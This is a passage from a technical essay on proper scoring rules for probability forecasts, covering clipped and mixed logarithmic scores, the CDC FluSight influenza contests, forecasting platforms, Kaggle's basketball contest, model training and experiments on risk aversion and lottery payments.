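The threshold weights give another way to see it. For any proper rule, the score for an event that happens changes with the forecast at the rate $(1-p)\,w(p)$. Under the clipped logarithm this rate is $1/p$ between 1% and 99% and zero elsewhere, so

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \ \text{ from 1\% to 99\%}, \qquad w(p) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

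This is the logarithmic rule with all its thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, as in the bounded scores of Flores and colleagues. The best and worst scores differ by $\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01 = \ln 99$, or 4.60, which is also the integral of $1/q$ from 0.01 to 0.99.

A scorer who insists on a floor can also make it proper by treating every forecast below 2.68% as zero and every forecast above 97.32% as 100%. Forecasters with beliefs in those ranges would have reported 0% or 100% anyway. The resulting score gives no weight to thresholds below 2.68% and puts a lump of weight at 2.68%, about as large as the weight that the logarithm spreads between 1% and 2.68%. Clipping at 1% keeps that weight spread out, so forecasts of 1% and 2% still receive different scores.

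With three or more outcomes, clipping is easy to get wrong. A scorer who raises each small probability to 1% must also shrink the others, because otherwise the score is $\ln \max(p_i, 0.01)$, which is the same as putting a floor under it. Suppose someone gives three outcomes 60%, 39.5% and 0.5%. The scorer should raise the last to 1% and multiply the other two by 0.99/0.995. The result has the best expected logarithmic score, for a person with those beliefs, of any forecast without entries below 1%. If the scorer instead raises the small entry and divides everything by the new total, which is quicker, forecasters have a slight reason to report zero, because a report of 0% then counts as 0.990% and a report of 0.5% as 0.995%.

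### Mixing in a little ignorance

Another common repair is to average each forecast with a uniform one. With a share of 2%, the scorer replaces a forecast $p$ for a yes-or-no event with

$$0.98\,p + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.98\,p + 0.01,$$

and scores that. No scored probability can then fall below 1%. But the logarithm rewards forecasters for making the scored number, rather than the reported one, equal to their belief. Someone who believes 10% should therefore solve $0.98\,p + 0.01 = 0.10$, which gives a report of 9.2%. Someone who believes 1% or less should report zero.

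The incentive to misreport is weaker than with the floor. A forecaster who honestly reports 10% is scored on 10.8%, for an expected loss of 0.0003. A forecaster who knows the formula can undo the mixing for any belief between 1% and 99%, and then gets the logarithmic score for that belief. This may not matter to scorers who only want to rank forecasters, but it should matter a little to those who want to use the probabilities, since the reports will be more extreme than the forecasters' beliefs.

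If the entry form accepts only numbers from 1% to 99%, forecasters know which number will be scored. The logarithmic score is then strictly proper for everyone whose belief lies within the limits, and everyone else gets the best expected score by entering the nearest limit. The scorer can't learn how far outside the limits a belief lies. Clipping, which moves extreme forecasts to the nearest limit before scoring, discards the same information, although a forecaster may still write 0.2% and mean it.

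### The influenza contests

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run influenza forecasting contests called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. For several years, teams had to assign a probability to each of many bins, such as each week in which the season might begin, or each tenth of a percentage point in the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness. A team that spreads its probabilities over 131 bins can easily assign zero to one of them.

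Under the rules on the CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* page, a team scored −10 if it gave zero probability to what happened or submitted no forecast. Read literally, these rules favoured zero over very small probabilities, because a forecast of 0.001% for the actual outcome would have scored −11.5. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the formula as $\max(-10, \ln p)$, which removes this oddity because no forecast can score below −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that a logarithmic score cut off at −10 is no longer proper.

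They are right, but the effect is very small. A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of 0.0045%, so teams gained by reporting zero only for bins to which they gave less than about 0.012%. A team could add at most 0.000045 to its expected score on any one bin, and less than 0.006 across 130 such bins.

A second modification did more harm. To reward "accuracy of practical significance", the CDC added up the probabilities of the actual bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. The neighbours were one week on either side for the timing of the season and, in later seasons, five bins on either side for the level of illness. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that a team can raise its expected score under this rule by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose a team thinks the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5.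 If it reports a probability of one third for each, its expected score is −0.27. If it gives week 4 a probability of 1, it scores 0 whichever of the three weeks is right, because week 4 is a neighbour of both the others.

Bracher's explanation is the same as for mixing. Adding up neighbouring bins amounts to blurring the forecast and then scoring it with the ordinary logarithm, so a forecaster does best to sharpen the forecast in advance until the blurred version matches their belief. This often means reporting zeros. If a team believes weeks 2 to 6 have chances of 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12, its best report is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for weeks 3 to 5 and zero for weeks 2 and 6. In another of Bracher's examples, a team that thinks week 2 is the most likely, with a 60% chance, does best to give week 2 zero and week 3 about 91%.

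Bracher then applied this sharpening to real forecasts that a Los Alamos National Laboratory team had submitted for the 2016/17 season. It improved the average score on each of the seven targets, by between 0.03 and 0.11. The smallest gain is five times the most a forecaster could expect from exploiting the floor. Some of the sharpened forecasts had gaps between the values they allowed, and Bracher thought them unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

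Bracher doubted that any team had deliberately exploited the score. But teams routinely tune their models to do well on the contest's score, and this could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*, which describes a combined forecast, acknowledges that the score was not strictly proper and says that the team did not modify its forecasts to exploit this. Most of the component models were tuned for the ordinary logarithmic score, but the combination was tuned for the CDC's version.

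In 2019, Nicholas Reich and colleagues answered Bracher's letter on the subject by defending scores that public health officials can interpret. From the 2019/20 season the CDC counted only the actual bin but kept the floor at −10. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change in counting to this exchange.

### Dropping the logarithm

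When FluSight resumed after the first years of the pandemic, it asked for forecasts of hospital admissions. According to Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, the evaluations for 2014/15 to 2019/20 used the logarithmic score and those for 2021/22 to 2024/25 used the weighted interval score. Bracher and Reich, who had disagreed in 2019, were two of the four researchers who made the case for the weighted interval score in 2021.

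For the weighted interval score, a team states its median and a set of ranges, such as the range it thinks will contain the outcome with 80% probability. The score penalizes the width of each range and the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The score is proper, and with many ranges it approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which is also proper. If a team is certain that there will be 60 admissions and there are 190, its penalty is 130. Scorers don't have to choose a floor, because the penalty for ruling out what happened depends on how far the outcome was from the forecast and is always finite.

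There was also a practical reason. Covid forecasters used this format because the outbreak's size varied so much between places that they couldn't agree on sensible bins. A few ranges aren't enough to calculate a logarithmic score.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts of a count. One has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual count is 190, to which both gave a very low probability. The first forecast has the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it was more spread out. The second has the smaller weighted interval penalty (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer. They argue that the second forecast would have prepared a hospital better, since its pessimistic scenario was 128 beds and the first's was 118. Under FluSight's old floor, both forecasts would have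 scored −10 if the count had been somewhat larger, and the score could not have ranked them. They concede that the logarithm may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

### Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score but limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The site rescales the score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100. With these limits, the best possible score is 99.9 and the worst is −897, so a forecaster who enters 0.1% for something that happens needs nine nearly perfect forecasts to make up for it.

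Metaculus says it prefers the logarithm to the Brier score because the logarithm is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%, and forecasting consequential events with such probabilities is one of its main goals. The entry limit reduces this sensitivity only for the most extreme forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that happens still loses 2.3 points more, in natural logarithms, than one who gave it 1%. But forecasts of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$ both become 0.1%, which removes the infinite loss and the difference in penalty that Selten thought unjustified. The expected loss from forecasting $p$ when $q$ is correct can still differ from the expected loss from forecasting $q$ when $p$ is correct.

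The limit barely affects honest forecasters' scores on such a site. Someone who is certain, and right, loses 0.001 by having to say 99.9%. The same limit would have ruined the Californian earthquake test, where the average chance for each combination of place and magnitude was about 0.01%. Modellers would have had to state at least 0.1% for every combination, ten times the average.

For questions about quantities and dates, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast and caps the density at about 35. The cap guards against the artificial spikes that entrants placed in the 2005 competition. Metaculus calls the resulting score proper, which is exactly true if forecasters see and submit the curve with the addition already included, because the addition then limits what they can enter. If the site adds it afterwards, the scored forecast is a mixture of about 99% the submitted curve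 and 1% the uniform density. A forecaster whose believed density is 3 at some point then does best to submit about 3.02, though forecasters are unlikely to make such a small adjustment.

According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Forecasters may enter 0% and 100%, but the scores distinguish poorly between small probabilities, because the quadratic penalty for a missed event is already close to its maximum at a forecast of 10%. A logarithmic score clipped at 1% still penalizes a missed event twice as much after a forecast of 1% as after one of 10%, so clipping sacrifices much less of the ability to distinguish between small probabilities than switching to the Brier score does.

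A proper rule for single forecasts doesn't guarantee a proper contest. Good Judgment Open scores each forecaster every day and averages the days, and many questions close as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question covers two periods, with a 10% chance that the event happens in the first and, failing that, a 10% chance in the second. The probability that it happens at all is 19%. If it happens in the first period, the forecaster's first entry is the whole score, and otherwise it is only half. The entry therefore carries more weight in the cases where the answer is "yes", and the best first entry under the Brier score is not 19% but

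$$\frac{0.1 + 0.09 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 26\%.$$

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the site's scoring is improper and finds that the effect is large. Metaculus avoids the problem by counting each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero, so every day's weight is fixed in advance.

### Kaggle's basketball contest

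Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, holds one each spring on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible game. The contest originally used the logarithmic penalty, which data scientists call log loss. Michael Lopez, who won the first contest with a partner in 2014, later argued for changing the rule in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*.

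Lopez's complaint was that only the top few entries won money and the tournament has just 63 scored games, not that the scoring rule was improper. With such prizes, an infinite penalty does not deter entrants, because an entry with a terrible score wins as much as one in the middle. Lopez estimated that in 2014, calling a single first-round upset with probability 1 would have raised the pair's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. The person who originally finished ahead of them had submitted the same forecasts under several names, changing one upset each time, and lost the place when Kaggle found out.

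Lopez wanted entrants to predict the winning margin instead, but Kaggle chose the Brier score. In *Model Deep Dive*, Pleuss and Turner, who have competed since 2021, date the switch to 2023. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) describes a contest still scored that way this year.

Switching from the logarithmic score to the halved Brier score weakens the incentive to gamble for a prize but does not remove it. Suppose one entrant gives an underdog 100% and everyone else gives it 5%. If the underdog wins, that entrant avoids a penalty of 3.00 under the logarithmic score and 0.90 under the halved Brier score. These savings are 4.3 and 3.6 times the penalty for a 50% forecast under the same score, so the lucky forecast is worth about a sixth less after the switch.

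### Training a model

People who train forecasting models with the logarithmic score face the same infinite penalty, but they seldom need a floor on the probabilities. Training this way maximizes the likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular way to estimate a distribution. Flores and colleagues say that people choose log loss or squared error for training largely because both are differentiable, so a computer can work out which small change to the model would improve the score.

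A typical model for yes-or-no events first calculates a number $x$ that can take any value and then turns it into a probability, $p = e^x/(1+e^x)$. This is never exactly zero, apart from rounding. If the event happens, the logarithmic score improves with $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln p = 1 - p,$$

which never exceeds 1. The penalty has no limit, but the correction that one surprising example applies to $x$ does. For the halved Brier score, the rate is $2p(1-p)^2$, which shrinks to nothing as $p$ approaches zero. At a forecast of 1%, the two rates are 0.99 and 0.02, and at 0.01% they are 1.00 and 0.0002.

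In training, the logarithmic score strongly corrects a model that was confidently wrong, while the Brier score barely corrects it. Clipping removes the correction entirely for forecasts below the clipping point, because the score is flat there. If the clipping point is above 0.5%, a model that gave 0.5% to an event that happened learns nothing from the mistake. This is harmless when a scorer grades people, who can still report honestly when other forecasts would score equally well, but a training procedure stops adjusting the model where the score is flat.

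## How often the choice of rule changes the result, and how forecasters react

Contest organisers have spent years choosing between the two rules and repairing the logarithmic one. Whether that effort matters depends on how often the rules disagree about who forecast best. Several researchers who scored the same forecasts under both rules found close agreement in some settings and almost none in others. The worst disagreement came largely from forecasters who claimed to be certain and were wrong.

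### An exam marked in probabilities

On the midterm exam in Stanford University's introductory graduate course in decision analysis, students assign probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions, and teachers mark them by the logarithmic rule. Bickel rescored five years of these exams, taken by 1,030 students, under the quadratic and spherical rules. The rank correlation between students' total marks under the logarithmic and quadratic rules was 0.991, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

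A rank correlation of $\rho$ among $N$ people corresponds to a typical change of about $N\sqrt{(1-\rho)/6}$ places. At 0.991, that is about four places in a class of 100. Correlations on single questions varied more, from 0.906 to 0.999. On a typical question, a tenth of the students would have lost about 5% in rank under the quadratic rule, and on one question a tenth would have lost at least 21%.

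These changes happen because the quadratic rule is not local. On one question, 28% of the class would have been involved in cases where a student got an equal or higher mark than a classmate who gave the right answer a higher probability. Bickel thinks a teacher would find such marks hard to defend.

When a question has only two possible answers, every strictly proper rule gives the better score to whoever gave the actual outcome more probability, so the choice of rule cannot change how forecasters rank on that question. In Bickel's simulations with 100 forecasters, the correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rankings was exactly 1 for two answers, 0.982 for four and 0.954 for eight.

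The exam may understate the disagreement, because the students knew they would be marked with the logarithmic rule. If a certain and correct answer earns 6.67 points (100 for a perfect paper) and an answer of 25% for each option earns nothing, a student who gives the right answer 1% loses 15.5 points. The students therefore had good reason to avoid tiny probabilities, where the two rules differ most.

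Staël von Holstein found less agreement in two studies, published in 1970, that scored people with the quadratic rule. In the first, 72 people forecast stock prices, each time with five possible outcomes. The correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rankings ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 over ten sessions. It was 0.864 for average scores, which corresponds to a typical change of 11 places. In the second, 30 people forecast the weather, and the correlation was 0.876. One forecaster ranked 11 places higher under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic one, and another ranked nine places lower. Staël von Holstein still concluded that the rules gave essentially the same rankings. Agreement may have been lower than in the exam partly because participants expected a quadratic score, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and number of outcomes.

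### How yes-or-no forecasts come to be ranked differently

For yes-or-no questions, the rules can disagree about which forecaster did better only when penalties are added up over several questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them 99% and 5%, and another gave each of them 30%. The halved quadratic penalties add up to 0.90 and 0.98, so the first forecaster wins. The logarithmic penalties add up to 3.01 and 2.41, so the second wins. The rules differ in how much better a forecaster's other forecasts must be to make up for one bad miss.

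Better calibration does not remove the disagreement. Foster and Hart separate a forecaster's calibration error from refinement, the part of the average score that would remain if that error were corrected. They point out that refinement scores under different proper rules need not move together. For example, suppose an event happens on 10% of days and two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated:

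| Forecasts | Average quadratic penalty (halved) | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on half the days, 20% on the other half | 0.080 | 0.250 |
| 6% on nine days in ten, 46% on the tenth | 0.076 | 0.273 |

The first forecaster knows which days nothing can happen on, which is valuable to people who act on very small risks. The second is better at identifying the dangerous days. The second forecaster scores better under the quadratic rule and the first under the logarithmic rule, even though neither has ever stated a wrong probability.

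The mixture of questions matters too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test in which half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. Under the Brier score, perfect foresight on the first half improves the average score about five times as much as perfect foresight on the second half. Under the logarithmic score, it improves the average about three and a half times as much. The paper recommends reporting both scores, along with a measure of calibration.

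### Forecasts of world events

Merkle and Steyvers found much less agreement between the rules. They compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions on a website where members of the public forecast world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15. The person in third place under the Brier score came last under the logarithmic score, and the person in fourth place came first.

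Merkle and Steyvers could not share the original forecasts, but they published artificial ones that imitate them and produce the same two rankings. Of the 210 artificial forecasts, 49 are exactly 0% or 100%, and six of those are wrong. Merkle and Steyvers avoided infinite penalties by replacing 0% with 0.01% and 100% with 99.99%. Each of the six wrong forecasts then receives a penalty of 9.21, which adds 0.44 to a forecaster's average over 21 questions. The best and worst averages among the ten real forecasters were only 0.59 apart.

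The choice of 0.01% therefore has a large effect on the ranking. Rescoring the artificial forecasts with other replacements for zero gives:

| Lowest probability allowed | Rank correlation with the Brier order |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.83 |

The forecaster with the best Brier score also has the best logarithmic score when the limit is 1%, but ranks third on the logarithmic score when the limit is 0.01%. This is close to what Selten feared, since the order depends on a very small number that no evidence supports. A defender of the logarithm can answer that these people claimed certainty and were wrong 12% of the time, which deserves a heavy penalty. But that doesn't determine whether the penalty should be 4.6 or 9.2, and that choice changed the rankings a great deal here.

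In a second comparison, the choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic rule made almost no difference. Merkle and Steyvers compared the forecasts of 624 people with the group's average forecast. Under the Brier score, the group average beat 519 people, or 83%. The share stayed just above 80% under every rule in the beta family that weights high and low thresholds equally, including the logarithmic rule. But under a rule that puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with an average threshold of about 10%, the group average beat only 333 people, or 53%.

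The group average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to the changes that did occur. A rule that concentrates on low thresholds penalizes this heavily. Merkle and Steyvers found that rules with the same average threshold mostly gave similar results when that average was between 20% and 80%. In these data, the relative weight given to misses and false alarms therefore mattered more than the choice between the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

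### Why cautious people shade their forecasts

All these studies compare forecasts that people had already made. A scoring rule can also change the forecasts people report, especially if they are paid according to their score. A proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for people who care solely about their average payment, and many people dislike risk.

A risk-averse forecaster shades her report towards 50% because an extra dollar is worth less to her when she is already well paid. Let $r$ be her belief, $p$ her report, and $u'$ the value she puts on an extra dollar at a given payment. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike, her best report satisfies

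$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{u'(S(p,1))}{u'(S(p,0))}.$$

If she reports more than 50%, the payment is larger when the event happens, so the last fraction is below 1 and she understates the odds. Her best report lies between 50% and her belief, and is closer to 50% the more risk averse she is.

If her utility is exponential, $u(x) = -e^{-x/R}$, the logarithmic rule gives a simple formula for her report. Her risk tolerance, $R$, is roughly the largest sum for which she would accept an even chance of winning $R$ or losing half of it. If the payment is a constant plus $b \ln p$, the odds she reports are her true odds raised to the power $1/(1 + b/R)$. With $b = R$, a belief of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes a report of 3 to 1, or 75%.

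Bickel compared the distortion under the three common rules. He put them on his common scale, which fixes what a perfect forecast and a forecast of equal probabilities earn. If the difference between those two payments is a tenth of the forecaster's risk tolerance, the best reports are:

| Belief | Report under the quadratic rule | Report under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.4% | 58.8% |
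| 75% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

The logarithmic rule distorts reports less, except near 0 and 100%, and its largest distortion is smaller than that of either other rule. Bickel found this surprising because the logarithmic rule can impose an infinite loss. But a forecaster can avoid that loss by never reporting zero. How far she shades her report depends on the gap between what she would be paid if the event happens and if it doesn't, given that report. On Bickel's scale, this gap is smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule for reports up to about 90%.

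Bickel thought the distortion from risk aversion was minor for either rule. If a forecaster's risk tolerance is \$10,000, keeping $b$ below \$1,400 limits the distortion on yes-or-no questions to three percentage points. The distortion is much larger under some other assumptions. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes an event has a 90% chance does best to report 64% under the quadratic rule.

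Smaller payments do not reliably remove the effect of risk aversion on forecasters' reports. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a review of ways to elicit beliefs, note that experimental subjects often act as if they were risk averse even when little money is at stake. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that if a person's aversion to risk is constant relative to the size of the payments, shrinking all the payments by the same factor does not change the person's report.

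### An experiment with three payment rules

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested how people respond when the scoring rule changes. They paid 48 Princeton students to forecast moves in recorded matches of a game. In each match, two players had repeatedly chosen green or red, with payoffs that gave each a reason to be unpredictable. After playing the game themselves, the students saw the first five rounds of each of seven matches and forecast one player's next five moves, learning the actual move after each forecast.

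Each student worked under one rule throughout, with 16 students per rule. If a student gave probability $p$ to the colour the player chose, the payment in dollars was $p$ under the linear rule, $1 - (1-p)^2$ under the quadratic rule and $1 + 0.45 \ln p$ under the logarithmic rule. Because a student who wrongly forecast 0% would have owed an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule, Palfrey and Wang limited forecasts under all three rules to between 10% and 90%. The worst possible result was a loss of about four cents.

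| | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50%, in percentage points | 19.4 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| Forecasts of exactly 10% or 90% | 33.2% | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| Calibration slope (1 is perfect, 0 is uninformative) | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, as theory predicts, although only a third of them reached the limits. Forecasts under the quadratic rule were on average 60% further from 50% than those under the logarithmic rule, although both rules are proper and should have produced the same forecasts. Neither of these two rules produced more accurate or better calibrated forecasts.

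Palfrey and Wang doubted that risk aversion explained the difference, and the payments support their view. At a report of 75%, the two possible payments differ by 50 cents under the quadratic rule and 49 cents under the logarithmic one, so a risk-averse student should move the report toward 50% by about the same amount under both. Palfrey and Wang suggested that a dislike of losses might explain why so few students went to the limits, since only a forecast of 10% for the chosen colour could lose money, but this could not explain the difference at less extreme forecasts.

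Part of the explanation may be that the logarithmic rule penalized unfounded confidence more heavily. The players chose each colour about half the time. A student who reported 90% for an even chance lost 16 cents on average under the quadratic rule and 23 cents under the logarithmic one, so students who learned from their payments had more reason to move back towards 50% under the logarithmic rule. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also had only four groups of four students per rule, and students saw the forecasts of others in their group.

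Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest another explanation for the better calibration under the two proper rules. The students may have overreacted to recent moves under every rule, and risk aversion may have hidden some of the overreaction by pulling their reports towards 50%. A student whose utility is the logarithm of the payment would even report honestly under the linear rule. Since nobody can observe the students' true beliefs, the data can't rule out this explanation.

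### Payments in lottery tickets

The standard remedy for risk aversion works only for bounded rules. Instead of paying money, the experimenter lets the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. A person who prefers the prize to nothing should want the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. But a chance must lie between 0 and 1, and no rescaling can fit the whole logarithmic score into that range. Schlag and colleagues make this point, as does Healy (2026) in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides. The experimenter therefore has to truncate the logarithmic score to use it this way.

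Healy describes a version that needs no formula. A subject sees a list of 100 choices, each between "\$8 if the event happens" and "\$8 with a chance of $k$%", for $k$ from 1 to 100. The experimenter draws one row at random and pays according to the subject's choice in that row. Someone who thinks the event is 30% likely should prefer the bet on the event in the first 29 rows and the stated chance from row 31 on. If every row is equally likely to be drawn, the list is equivalent to a quadratic rule. Drawing some rows more often gives other proper rules, and the probability of drawing a row serves as the threshold weight. The logarithmic rule's weights add up to infinity, so no set of probabilities can match them.

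Limited payments also support the quadratic rule, without relying on neutrality. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the curve $G$, which equals $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$, stays between −1 and 1. The total threshold weight is the total change in slope, so it can't exceed 2. The quadratic rule puts a weight of 2 on every threshold, and any other rule must have less than 2 somewhere. The quadratic rule therefore gives the strongest guaranteed incentive when the experimenter has no idea what the subject believes. A logarithmic rule clipped at 1% and 99% and rescaled to the same range has a weight of only 0.87 at 50%, but 2.4 at 10% and 22 at 1%. An experimenter who expects small probabilities would do better with the logarithmic rule.

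Lottery payments work less well in practice than in theory. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that the payments failed to make subjects neutral towards risk. Later experiments by Hossain and Okui and by Harrison and colleagues, which combined lottery payments with the quadratic rule and simple known probabilities, had better results. Healy describes a concern that the payments can make overstating a small probability look like a good deal to someone who forgets how unlikely the event is. Under the quadratic rule, raising a report from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of the prize by 6 percentage points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 34 if it does. Healy answers that every proper rule must offer such trade-offs, because at any report $p$ honesty requires the rate of loss if the event doesn't happen and the rate of gain if it does to be in the ratio of $p$ to $1-p$.

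### Contradictory findings and trained models

Schlag and colleagues found few firm conclusions in the experiments they reviewed. One study found that paying by the quadratic rule brought forecasts closer to what happened than simply asking for a number, and another found the opposite. A 1966 experiment favoured the linear rule over the quadratic one, but Palfrey and Wang's did not. The clearest pattern was that differences between methods were usually those risk aversion would produce. For example, people reported less extreme probabilities when the payments were steeper. Bickel cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the steepness of the payments mattered but the choice among the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules made little difference.

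In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast yes-or-no events, using five different proper rules as the reward. The models differed more in calibration and in how they used the probability scale than in overall accuracy. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The model trained on the logarithmic rule had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

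These differences may arise because training stops before the model reaches the best possible forecasts, and the rules differ in how strongly they correct its remaining errors. Concern about money can't explain them.

### Paying people and judging theories

Selten wanted to judge theories, which involves no payments, so neither risk aversion nor the impossibility of collecting an infinite fine is a reason to choose one rule over another for his purpose.

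The ranking studies are more relevant, because scoring two theories on the same choices takes the same arithmetic as scoring two students on the same exam. But a high correlation between the rules across a large class is weak evidence that they will agree on which of two theories is better. Both rules will rank a strong student above a weak one, but they may order two students of similar ability differently. Theories can also produce much smaller probabilities than people usually state. A formula such as the one for costly mistakes can assign $10^{-10}$ to many choices at once, so the rules would probably disagree about theories more often than they did about students on the Stanford exam.

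Payment rules can still affect the evidence that theorists use. Schotter and Trevino (2014) conclude from a review of laboratory work that elicited beliefs are meaningful despite the problems and that people generally act on them. Economists therefore test theories of how players form beliefs against the probabilities players report. In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, the reported probabilities were on average 16 points from 50% under one proper rule and 10 points under the other. A theory that predicts confident beliefs would fit the first set of reports better, even if the students' beliefs were the same under both rules.
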